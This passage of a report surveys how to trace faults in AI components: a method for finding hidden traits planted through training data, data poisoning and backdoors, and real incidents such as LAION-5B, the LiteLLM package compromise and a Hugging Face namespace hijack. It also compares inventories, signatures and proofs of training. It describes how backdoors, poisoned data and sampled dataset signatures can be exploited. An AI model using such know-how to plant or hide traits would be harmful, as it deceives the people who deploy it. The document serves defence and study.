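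Averaging the changes isn't enough, because a useful skill may change the weights much more than the trait does. STIFLE therefore also takes account of how much each kind of change varies between datasets. In the simplest case, this means dividing the average by the variance. With invented figures for one trait and one skill, the calculation looks like this:

| | Average change | Variance between datasets | Average ÷ variance |
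|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Useful skill | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

The skill's average is five times as large as the trait's, but after the division the trait is 80 times as large as the skill. For a real model, with billions of weights that may change together, the estimate is

> *S*⁻¹ × (average change in the weights),

where *S* is a matrix that records how the changes vary between datasets. Egan and colleagues prove that the result points close to the trait if the trait is much more consistent than any skill, is not needed for the tasks, and the datasets are varied enough.

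They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with teachers that preferred particular animals and ten tasks unrelated to animals. For each task they evaluated, they estimated the trait from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's weights. This removed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the task. To identify the trait, they exaggerated it instead. The model then mentioned the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is.

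STIFLE is the only of these methods for subliminal data that doesn't require knowing the trait. However, it always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find, so a person has to check what the result means. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one model and leave backdoors, which appear only under certain conditions, to future work.

STIFLE also depends on lineage, because the investigator needs the base model and several datasets known to come from the same teacher. A developer who mixed the output of several teachers without recording which teacher produced which examples could not group the data as STIFLE requires. Provenance can therefore help investigators discover an unknown trait, as well as find the models affected by a known one.

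### What someone has to have kept

The methods differ most in what the investigator must already have:

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping and forgetting (Shan and colleagues) | The model, all its training data, one successful attack | The poisoned examples |
| CodeTracer (Gao and colleagues) | The fine-tuning files, one bad suggestion | Files with the same unsafe code |
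| Tracing in a retrieval store | The stored documents, one bad answer | The poisoned documents |
| Tracing in federated learning | Weight changes saved during training, one wrong answer | The participants responsible |
| STIFLE (Egan and colleagues) | The base model, several datasets from one teacher | The hidden trait |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | The fine-tuned model and its base model | The affected task and the biased content |
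| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | The model | The hidden behaviour |

The last two methods need no training data, but they can only identify what is wrong with a model. The methods that trace a fault to particular examples, documents or participants all need either material retained from training or the contents of the retrieval store.

The insurer with the tampered repair invoices is better placed than most investigators, because it already knows from the security advisory which phrase to look for. It also has all three datasets it used for fine-tuning. It can search for the phrase in the claims it bought, even though the broker won't say where they came from. The phrase may occur in honest claims too, so the engineers would have to check whether claims containing it were always approved.

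To check the models further up the chain, the insurer can write pairs of test claims that are identical except for the phrase. It can give them to its own assistant, to the small company's model as originally downloaded, and to the base model if that is available. If the small company's model already favours claims with the phrase, the fault entered before the insurer did any training. If only the insurer's version does, its own fine-tuning is the likelier cause. The base model may not be able to judge claims at all, and then the test would reveal little about it.

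These tests could identify which stage introduced the fault without anyone disclosing their data, but they couldn't identify the dataset. If the fault came from the small company's fine-tuning, the insurer would have to ask the company to search its training files, and the company remembers only that it used "some public invoice data".

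## Incidents in which the components could not be traced

Nobody can rerun a real incident with better records, as researchers can with an experiment. Judging what complete records would have changed therefore requires looking at who could have known about the fault, how it was discovered, and how long it then took to find everyone it affected.

### Five billion known addresses

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the open web. Developers used it to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, helped pay for LAION-5B, according to 404 Media. Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material.

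Public chats found by 404 Media show that LAION's leaders knew such images might have got into their datasets. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that the images came from a wide array of sources, so avoiding a few notorious websites would not have solved the problem. But LAION could have looked for the images as Thiel's team at Stanford later did, by comparing hashes with those of abuse images already known to the authorities.

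Researchers found more than 1,000 child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. They checked only part of the dataset, so there were probably thousands more, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). Comparing hashes also misses any image that nobody has catalogued yet.

LAION withdrew its datasets and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, but neither step removed existing copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images on their machines unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it. Nobody had a list of these people, and LAION probably couldn't have compiled one because it distributed only links.

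Stable Diffusion was easy to connect with LAION-5B because its makers had said what they used. A developer that used the dataset without saying so would have escaped notice. Models that other people had built from Stable Diffusion were also hard to find, since most models on Hugging Face are listed without a base model. The search for affected models was therefore never really finished. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford team advised anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete that set or get help cleaning it, and wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

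LAION-5B had unusually good provenance, since it gave a web address for every image. The addresses allowed outsiders to find the abuse images in the dataset, but didn't keep them out, because LAION didn't check the images themselves. A record of which models were trained on the dataset would have shortened the later search for those models, but the models' developers would have had to provide it.

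### A million reports without an address

In 2025, Amazon scanned data from the public web for known abuse images before training its models on it, but could not say where the images came from. The company removed any matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house that passes such reports to the police. Amazon filed 1,098,047 of these reports that year. In 2024, NCMEC had received 67,000 AI-related reports from all companies combined.

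In January 2026, it became public that Amazon had reported child sexual abuse material from its AI work without identifying the sources. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes an NCMEC official who called the reports "inactionable" because they contained almost nothing about where the images had come from, who had shared them, or whether they were still online. Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from external sources and did not have these details. Other companies had sent NCMEC far fewer reports from their AI work, but those reports contained enough detail to act on, so keeping such information was evidently possible.

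Three months later, Amazon (2026) wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had opened an inquiry, that it had identified web addresses "where available" for the confirmed images and given them to NCMEC. Amazon did not explain in the letter where the addresses came from. The team that filed the reports may not have had access to the crawler's logs, or Amazon may have gone back to whoever supplied the data. An outsider in January would have concluded that nobody had recorded the sources, and that conclusion would have been at least partly wrong.

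The delay mattered because NCMEC must know which website hosts an image before it can request the image's removal. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the average time from such a request to removal at 2.6 days. For the earliest of Amazon's reports, NCMEC probably waited more than a year for a web address.

The letter also revealed that most of the reports were wrong. Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to count loose matches. Human reviewers confirmed only 4,376 of the results, or 0.4%, as abuse material, and the company retracted the rest. Even if Amazon had attached an address to every report, investigators would have looked at about 250 harmless images for each illegal one unless people had reviewed the results first. Amazon now provides both human review and sources, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*,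 which adds that NCMEC told Grassley in August 2026 that reporting had significantly improved.

Stanford CIS explains that NCMEC's own form was also imprecise, since companies ticked the same box for known abuse images in training data, newly generated images, and text prompts that asked for such images. Without further details, nobody could tell Amazon's reports from evidence that people were generating abuse images with AI on an enormous scale, and the public misunderstood the figures for months. NCMEC has since separated the figures. Excluding Amazon's reports, more than 182,000 reports in 2025 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

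Better records of sources would have given NCMEC the source addresses within days instead of months, if someone had also checked the matches. The records would not have changed Amazon's models, because the company had removed the matching images before training.

### An unannounced base model

Developers sometimes know what a component is and don't tell their customers. Anysphere, an American company, makes Cursor, a programming tool with more than a million daily users. On 19 March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code in Cursor. According to a letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), which relies mostly on press reports, Anysphere announced that it had made Composer 2 by further training a base model, but did not say which one. The letter says that within hours, a developer examining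 the data that Cursor sends and receives noticed an internal name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

Anysphere then confirmed it, and one of its founders called the omission "a miss". Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, identifies Kimi K2.5 as the base. The team chose it for how well it knew code, tracked a program's state, and predicted Cursor's own code, and for how efficiently it would run.

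Everyone who had used Composer 2 was affected, so identifying them took no time. But customers learned about the base model only because Anysphere had left a revealing name in its traffic. If the company had changed the name, customers would have had little other evidence, because they use Composer 2 as a service and never receive weights to compare with another model's.

It is less clear that this was a security failure. The committees asked Anysphere for every test it had run to look for a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, and for its reasons if it had run none, but they did not allege that anyone had found one. They were concerned that Cursor can read its customers' source code, which may include password systems, encryption and trade secrets, and that Moonshot is subject to Chinese law. A customer could reasonably want to know about the base model for these reasons, even without evidence of a fault.

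Anysphere did much of the work on Composer 2 itself. According to VentureBeat, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. This is a fair answer to the complaint that Cursor had merely relabelled someone else's model, but it does little to address worries about backdoors, because some backdoors have survived extensive later training in experiments.

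Even if Anysphere had named its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on the first day, it might still have been unable to tell customers what that model had learned from. American developers accuse Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with American models and train their own models on the answers. The accusation comes from Moonshot's competitors, though the White House has made similar ones. If the accusation is true, Kimi K2.5 learned partly from synthetic data generated by models whose own training data is secret.

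The committees are still investigating. They also wrote to Airbnb in April and sent DoorDash similar questions in July, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They acknowledge that companies have ordinary reasons to choose Chinese models, such as low cost and the freedom to customise them.

As far as anyone knows, disclosure at launch would not have prevented any harm, but it would have let customers with strict rules about suppliers decide whether to use the model before giving it their code. If someone finds a fault in Kimi K2.5, Cursor's customers will now know that it concerns them, unlike customers of a company that has kept its base model secret.

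### A trusted name with a new owner

A record can also be accurate when written and become misleading later. On Hugging Face, programs usually fetch a model by a name in the form "owner/model". If the owner deletes their account, anyone can register the owner's name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker could use this to replace a model that people already trust.

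The attack is easier to notice when the owner just deletes the account, because programs that request the model get an error until an attacker registers the name and uploads something else under it. It is harder to notice when the owner has first transferred the model to another account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the original account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and the same programs start downloading the attacker's model.

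Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from a catalogue. Both catalogues listed models whose owners no longer existed on Hugging Face. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their computer. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. They removed the code afterwards, and they report no case of a criminal doing the same thing.

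Hugging Face knew when an owner had deleted an account, and the companies that ran the catalogues could have checked. Google had marked the models in its catalogue as verified, but this meant that they would run on its service, not that they still had the same owner. Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed.

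People who fetch models directly are harder to protect. The researchers searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects, including some well-known ones, that referred to names anyone could claim. They found more references in documentation, example notebooks and default settings. Nobody can search private code the same way, so the number of exposed companies is unknown.

An AIBOM that listed these models by name would, if anything, have made matters worse, because an adopter who checked it after an attack would have found the expected owner and model. Lists of image addresses have the same weakness when web domains expire. A record prevents this attack if it identifies one exact version of the files and the program loads only that version. Hugging Face already lets programs request a model by version identifier as well as by name.

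### Forty minutes or five hours

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to many language models in the same way. Developers download it more than 95 million times a month, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python libraries. These versions searched computers for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

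According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers probably got in through another component, the security scanner Trivy, which the maintainers ran whenever they built a new version. Someone had compromised Trivy, and the attackers seem to have used credentials stolen through it to publish on PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. LiteLLM's public source code remained clean. Anyone who compared it with the package on PyPI could have seen the difference, but few people do that before installing an update.

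The malware was discovered by accident. Integrity360, a security company, reports that the malware in the second version started copies of itself until it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch, whose researchers then investigated. The first version did not contain the file that caused the crash, so if the attackers had released only the first version, they might have collected passwords for much longer.

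The published accounts don't agree on how long people were at risk:

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers publish the first malicious version | LiteLLM and Integrity360 |
| 10:52 | Attackers publish the second | Integrity360 |
| About 11:19 | PyPI blocks both versions, "about 40 minutes" after the first appeared | LiteLLM |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch discovers the malware | Integrity360 |
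| 16:00 | End of the period for which users should check their installations | LiteLLM |

At least one of these times is probably wrong, since PyPI is unlikely to have blocked the packages half an hour before anyone discovered the malware. The maintainers may have chosen 16:00 to be safe.

Many affected developers had installed LiteLLM without choosing to, because other libraries they used, such as frameworks for building AI agents, installed the newest version available. To find out whether this had happened, a company had to search the logs of every automated build it had run that day. A volunteer wrote programs that searched these logs for projects on GitHub and GitLab, and LiteLLM's maintainers published them the next day.

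This was a quick response, but the programs skip a log without warning if it has been deleted or the user lacks permission to read it. A company that kept no logs would therefore get the result "No matches found". By default, the programs also search only up to 12:44, more than three hours before the end of the period that the maintainers recommend checking.

A complete SBOM for each product would have made the question quicker to answer. It would not have prevented the attack, because LiteLLM was a well-known library from the expected source and the malicious versions were minutes old. LiteLLM's own SBOM might not have listed Trivy, because the scanner was used to build the library and was not part of it.

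Some users avoided the attack because they had recorded an exact version number and set their installer to accept nothing else. LiteLLM's official ready-made installation did this, and the maintainers report that nobody who used it was affected. Requesting an exact version of a model would have defeated the researchers at Unit 42 in the same way. In both cases, the record protects users because a program enforces it.

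### The same search in ordinary software

Components are hard to trace even where the tools are older and no models are involved. After the Log4Shell flaw in the logging library Log4j became public in 2021, the US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to review the incident.

Hardly anyone could have known about the Log4j flaw before it was disclosed, but every organisation could in principle have checked whether it used the library. Most did not know, and nobody else could tell them. MeriTalk cites the board's finding that Log4j had no comprehensive "customer list" or list of the products containing it. Even sophisticated security teams struggled to find the library in their own systems.

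Federal News Network reports that one US government department told the board it had spent 33,000 hours on its response, equivalent to about 16 people working full time for a year. That figure covers the whole response, including fixing the systems, although people often quote it as the time lost for lack of an inventory. An inventory would have saved only the hours spent searching, which the figure doesn't list separately.

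The board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find the flaw (Friedman, 2022, *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make ‘SBOM’ functional*). Tidelift, which quotes the board at greater length, gives some of the reasons. Suppliers described the same component in different ways, and some left out the version. These differences made it hard for software to search the lists.

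Auditors found much the same defects on Hugging Face. SBOM standards have improved since 2021, so the board's finding may not apply to the SBOMs organisations produce today. It is still a reason not to assume that people who have an inventory will use it in an emergency.

Teams without an inventory could still look for Log4j and LiteLLM by scanning their computers for the libraries' files or searching their logs for version numbers. A suspect dataset leaves no such files in a model trained on it.

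### What a database of incidents can count

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, but a database can give a cause only if someone has already found it. This makes it hard to tell from them how often bad training data causes incidents, compared with bad software or careless use. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), an entry in one such database, names the library, both malicious versions and the group thought to be responsible. The entry's text is AI-generated, and it could include these details because LiteLLM's maintainers and several security companies had published their findings.

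An entry about a model that gave dangerous advice would usually be based on much less information. The advice might come from a poisoned document, an ordinary error on a web page, or the model's own mistake in combining two true statements. Unless the developer investigated and published the result, the entry could only describe what the model did.

A count of causes would be misleading if investigators could trace some causes more easily than others. Suppose that bad training data causes 40 out of 100 incidents and compromised software causes the other 60. Investigators trace a quarter of the first group and nine-tenths of the second, because software leaves files and logs behind. The database then contains 10 incidents attributed to training data and 54 attributed to software. Training data appears to cause 16% of the explained incidents, although it causes 40% of all incidents. A low count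 would therefore be poor evidence that training data is safe. It wouldn't be evidence that training data is dangerous either, because the database could look the same if training data really did cause few incidents.

### Faults that nobody reports

The incidents above are also a selected sample, because they became public when someone had a reason to publicise them. Palo Alto Networks sells security assessments, the House committees want American companies to rely less on Chinese models, and journalists prefer stories about large companies. Developers that had good records and fixed a problem quickly would have had no reason to announce it. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often missing records lead to harm, and they probably make developers' records look worse than they are on average.

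None of the six incidents is a confirmed case in which an outsider poisoned a model's training data and then used the result against the people who deployed it. Attackers are known to have exploited only the weaknesses in two pieces of ordinary software, LiteLLM and Log4j. Researchers staged the takeover of model names. Nobody has reported a backdoor in Composer 2. The abuse images in LAION-5B and Amazon's data did terrible harm to the children in them, but nobody is known to have planted the images to attack a model.

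This could mean that such attacks are rare. Stealing passwords through a software library is easier and brings results sooner than planting documents in the hope that a developer will train on them. It could also mean that people don't recognise the attacks when they happen. Most of these incidents were discovered through signs such as a crashed computer, a name left in network traffic, or a match with a list of known images, but a well-made backdoor doesn't cause crashes or match any list.

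The insurer learned about the tampered invoices from a security advisory. Without the advisory, it would have seen only that its claims assistant had approved some inflated repair bills. Because every insurer pays some of those, its staff would probably have attributed the losses to ordinary error, and no one would have reported an incident.

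## Tests of inventories, signatures and verified training records

Proposals for better records of AI components differ in whom the recipient has to trust. An inventory is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. A signature identifies that person and shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. If a separate platform runs the training and writes the record, the recipient no longer has to trust the trainer. A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the platform too. The stronger methods require more resources, and researchers have tested them only on small jobs.

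### Fifty optional fields

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a common list of fields for AIBOMs. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts the fields into seven groups:

| Group | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The AIBOM itself | 10 | Author, version, date, signature |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flow, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, hash, producer, training method |
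| Datasets | 10 | Hash, provenance, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

None of the fields is mandatory. The group also warns that an AIBOM alone does not provide enough security, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

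Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum. They also find some fields too open-ended. For example, software can't compare two suppliers' answers if they describe the same security control in different words. Their own list has 21 fields, 12 for datasets and nine for models. They say each field should cover information that suppliers can readily find and that is useful for responding to threats, and should mean the same thing to everyone who fills it in.

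Four of Friedman and Leiserson's fields do poorly on the first of these tests: a dataset's original sources, lineage, country of origin, and how people processed it. They keep these fields anyway and want suppliers to mark any gap as a known unknown. This seems right, because someone tracing poisoned data most needs sources and lineage. Their list also has a field for a dataset's version or date, which the G7 list lacks.

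Suppliers can write AIBOMs in either main format, CycloneDX or SPDX, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used one. However, *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) notes that CycloneDX can list a dataset but not record its role in training. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared both formats with 41 fields for AI security. SPDX covered the model's identity and test results well, while CycloneDX had few matching fields. Neither had a proper place for the results of backdoor tests.

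### An AIBOM for the claims assistant

Suppose the insurer had written an AIBOM when it built its claims assistant. A short version might look like this:

| Component | Supplier | Version | Origin and lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident descriptions | A university | Release 4, hash recorded | Police reports, listed by the university |
| Repair invoices | A public data site | Downloaded 12 March, hash recorded | Uploads from volunteers |
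| Labelled claims | A data broker | Delivered 2 March, hash recorded | **Withheld** by the broker |
| Fine-tuned model | A small company | Version 2.1, hash recorded | Made from the base model below. Fine-tuning data **unknown**: the company kept no list |
| Base model | A large developer | Version named by the small company, no hash | Web pages and public datasets, according to the developer. **Not checked** |
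| Retrieval store | The insurer | Changes daily, see log | Policy documents and correspondence |

Eight months later, the security advisory names the repair invoices and gives the hash of the altered version. The insurer searches its AIBOM and finds a match in the second row. The accident descriptions are unaffected if the university's list is right. The insurer can search the retrieval store directly.

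The other three rows don't settle the question, but the insurer can use them to decide what to do next. The broker knows its sources, so the insurer can ask whether it used the invoices, and can point to the contract if the broker refuses to answer. No list exists for the small company to hand over, so the insurer should go straight to testing that model with the attacker's phrase. It should also test the base model, if it can get a copy, because nobody has checked the developer's description.

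A matching hash can confirm that the insurer used the altered file, but a different hash is much weaker evidence that it didn't. If the broker had merged the invoices into its own dataset, the combined file would have an unrelated hash.

The AIBOM would have saved the insurer perhaps an afternoon and some fruitless calls to the small company. It could have helped more at the start, if someone had read the word "unknown" in it and asked whether to use that model at all.

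A supplier that wants to hide its sources can label them "unknown" instead of "withheld", and the reader can't tell. As a partial remedy, CISA advises suppliers to give recipients a way to ask about withheld security information, and it lets recipients treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential data is withheld. A buyer could apply the same rule to essential data marked "unknown".

Buyers could also require records by contract without waiting for a standard AIBOM. Friedman and Leiserson propose a clause requiring the supplier to keep an inventory good enough to assess newly discovered risks promptly. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software components. The buyer would not see the inventory and would have to rely on the supplier's word, but a supplier that lied could face legal action. If the insurer's contract had included such a clause, the small company would have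 had a reason to record which invoice data it used.

### A laboratory that tried to use AIBOMs

Nathanson and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, tested whether an AIBOM helps people judge a model's security. They first designed a very thorough form with ten categories, from training data to limits on use. Many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to sustain at scale.

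They then tried the form on the laboratory's internal language-model platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publisher had never released. The team recommended limiting the form to verifiable facts, recording the source of each answer, and accepting "undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. It also recommended separate forms for developers and for organisations that run models, because the two control different things.

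The team mainly learned that a list of components doesn't show how they combine to create a weakness, so it built a system that tests the model and attaches the results to its record. In a trial on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the system blocked a file in a format that can run code. It also blocked a model file in which the researchers had changed a single byte.

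The system was much worse at identifying what the model had learned. One test looked for contaminated data using the probabilities the model assigned to text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.646 on contaminated data and 0.512 in a control test. Each test used only 30 items, and the team treats the results as a reason to investigate further, not as conclusive.

An inventory also cannot record what a system encounters while running, though much of the system's behavior depends on it. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this limit of AIBOMs. An AI agent, for example, may start up, use outside tools on someone's behalf, and disappear when its task is finished. To investigate a prompt injection, the insurer would need a log of what the assistant read and did.

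### What a signature proves

To sign a model, its publisher computes a hash of every file and puts the hashes in a list. It then computes a signature for the list with a private key that only it should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, hash their own copy of the files, and compare the results with the list. C2PA is an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from. Because large models are usually stored as many files, its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests giving provenance for the separate parts instead of the model as a whole.

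Programs that required the original owner's signature would have rejected the models that researchers uploaded to Hugging Face under abandoned names. Signatures might not have stopped the attack on LiteLLM, because attackers who had stolen publishing credentials might have stolen the signing key too. Like a hash, a signature doesn't help if the data was already bad, and it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher.

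It is unclear how many public models have signatures. Nathanson and colleagues made hashes a required field in their framework but only recommended signatures. They also found no field in SPDX or CycloneDX for a signature on a model's files. A signature protects only people whose software checks it.

Datasets are harder to sign because they can be enormous. Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of a sample of the data, but this could miss the small changes that matter in poisoning. If the sample covers 1% of documents and an attacker alters 250 documents at random, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker alters only 20, the chance is 18%. An attacker who knows which documents are in the sample can alter the rest without being detected.

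Hashing an entire dataset may be practical for anyone who can afford to train a model on it. The publisher can build a Merkle tree by dividing the data into blocks, hashing each block, and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. The publisher only has to sign that last hash, which changes if anything in the data does. A machine that hashes one gigabyte a second would get through the 44 terabytes of FineWeb in about 12 hours, and the work is easy to divide among many machines.

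### Letting the training platform write the record

A trainer can sign a false list of datasets as easily as a true one. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a platform that removes this opportunity by running the training itself:

1. The developer uploads a starting model, a dataset and the training settings, but cannot upload any code to run.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container.
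3. It records the settings, the software environment and the results.
4. It hashes the inputs and outputs and signs an attestation, a statement that this training run used these inputs and produced these outputs.
5. It writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format that refers to the attestation, and signs that too.
6. Anyone with the platform's public key can check both signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash.

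Producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The training jobs were tiny and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Larger files take longer to hash, so producing an AIBOM for a real language model would take more time, though probably still very little compared with training it.

Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects changes to any recorded file. This is plausible given how hashes work, but they evaluated security by reasoning about types of attack and the defences against them, and they give no count of attacks tried and detected. They acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the platform by escaping from the container or stealing the platform's signing key. Poisoned data in a valid format also gets through, because the platform does not check what a model would learn from it.

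To provide these guarantees, the platform limits developers to a few approved procedures, because developers who could run their own code could falsify the record. The procedures currently cover sorting items into categories and predicting numbers, from tables or images, and cannot be used to train a chatbot. Everyone also has to trust whoever runs the platform, so the researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency back it.

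Other projects rely on special hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can run a program out of reach of the machine's owner and sign a statement of what it ran. One project, Atlas, uses an environment made by Intel to record training. This could give developers more freedom to run their own code, but they would need compatible hardware, and attackers have found ways to extract secrets from such environments.

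### Linking the records, and taking them back

AIBoMGen covers one training run, while TAIBOM, the framework that Safronov and colleagues propose, links several stages. TAIBOM uses signed records for each dataset, the training code, the resulting weights and the software that runs the finished model. Each record refers to the ones before it, so an adopter could trace a running system back to its data. If someone swaps the weights or edits a dataset after signing, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed record.

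The researchers compared TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks, including finding poisoned data and tracing the effects of a software flaw. TAIBOM did best on all four, but they compared the designs only on paper, without staging attacks or measuring speed. The poisoning detection they describe only detects changes made after someone signed the data. They caution that "trusted" does not mean "secure", since the chain depends on honest dataset providers and on the people who hold the signing keys.

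They have not yet worked out how to withdraw trust from a component that turns out to be bad. This is the insurer's problem, because the invoices, the assistant's weights and the finished assistant would all have valid signatures, and somebody would have to mark each one as suspect. The chain would make these records easy to find, but the owners of the later ones would still have to accept the warning and retrain.

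### Proving the training with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the trainer first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the training data without revealing it. For each training step, the trainer generates a proof that the change in the weights follows from the previous weights, the chosen examples and the declared training method. The system combines these proofs into one for the whole run.

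Akgül and colleagues report that the final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and that a recipient can check it in less than 0.2 seconds. Producing it is much slower, because each training step needs 17 to 31 seconds of proving. If the trainer proved the steps one at a time, a run of 1,000 would take 5 to 9 hours and one of 100,000 would take 19 to 36 days. The proofs also require simplified arithmetic, which made the models slightly worse at predicting text (perplexity rose by 2 to 3%).

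The method covers only fine-tuning with small adapters, which leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. Proving the pretraining of a large model would take far more work. Another team should reproduce the figures before anyone relies on them, especially since the paper includes long passages on unrelated subjects such as sensing people's movements with Wi-Fi.

If the method works as described, it could protect the insurer against some dishonest trainers. The small company could prove that it trained its model from a particular base model on a fixed dataset, without secretly changing the weights. It would also find it harder to hide a backdoor in its random choices, because the starting weights are public and the system can check how the trainer selected examples. But the insurer would still have to trust the base model, and the data could still be poisoned.

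The methods detect different kinds of tampering:

| What happened | Publisher's signature | Record from a training platform | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the model after release | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| The trainer edited the weights before release | Misses it | Detects it, if the platform is honest | Detects it |
| The trainer used different data from the data on record | Misses it | Detects it, if the platform is honest | Detects it |
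| Someone poisoned the data before anyone hashed it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

None of them detects the last kind, which affected the repair invoices, because a record can be accurate even when the data it describes is bad.

### Models with published training data

Some developers have avoided many of these measures by publishing nearly everything. The open OLMo models come with their training text, which outsiders can search. The Swiss AI Initiative documented the data for its Apertus models well enough to earn some of the best grades under the European template. Both projects released large models in 2025, with up to 32 billion parameters for OLMo and 70 billion for Apertus. Teams can therefore document a large language model in detail, at least if they plan to do so from the start and choose data they are willing to disclose.

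This doesn't show that a commercial developer could do the same cheaply, or that anyone has checked all of the text. But if the insurer had built its assistant on a model with searchable training data, it could have looked for the tampered invoices itself.

Apache Sourcelume, a project of the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, is trying to make such documentation routine. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes a standard record that lists a model's training datasets, how many tokens came from each, and whether the disclosure is complete, partial or withheld. Each entry refers to a separate record of the dataset's origin and licence. The project has tried its dataset records on DFM Mímir, a public training collection, using the tables in the collection's own report.

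Sourcelume's demonstration of a full training record uses a tiny model, so it is evidence that the format works, but not that a large developer could easily fill it in. Sourcelume publishes claims in a common form so that other people can compare and check them, but it doesn't decide whether they are true.

Some model producers don't know exactly what they trained on, although Nierbeck and Goodyear write that producers do. The small company in the insurer's story could not honestly choose "complete", and "undisclosed" would wrongly suggest that it had a list of its training data. A fourth option for data that nobody recorded would make the record more accurate.

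### Whether disclosure helps attackers

The most serious security objection to this openness is that a list of components may show attackers which software has known flaws and where to plant poisoned documents. The attack on image datasets through expired web domains depended on public lists of addresses, but researchers used the same lists to find the weakness, measure it and propose a fix.

The risk also depends on timing. A list of sources published after a model is finished can't help anyone poison that model, though it can help them poison the next one. Developers could reasonably wait a while before publicly naming small websites that anyone can edit.

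CISA allows suppliers to restrict who can see an SBOM, as long as authorised recipients can share it with each other and load it into their security tools. A developer could likewise give customers the full AIBOM and the public a shorter one. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs might eventually let outsiders check some claims about data that they never see.

### Who pays for the records

Small developers have fewer people to fill in forms, and the Johns Hopkins trial suggests that filling them in by hand is too much work even for a large laboratory. Friedman and Leiserson add that requiring AIBOMs before people agree on their contents would make suppliers prepare the same facts differently for each customer. That would be hardest on companies without a compliance department.

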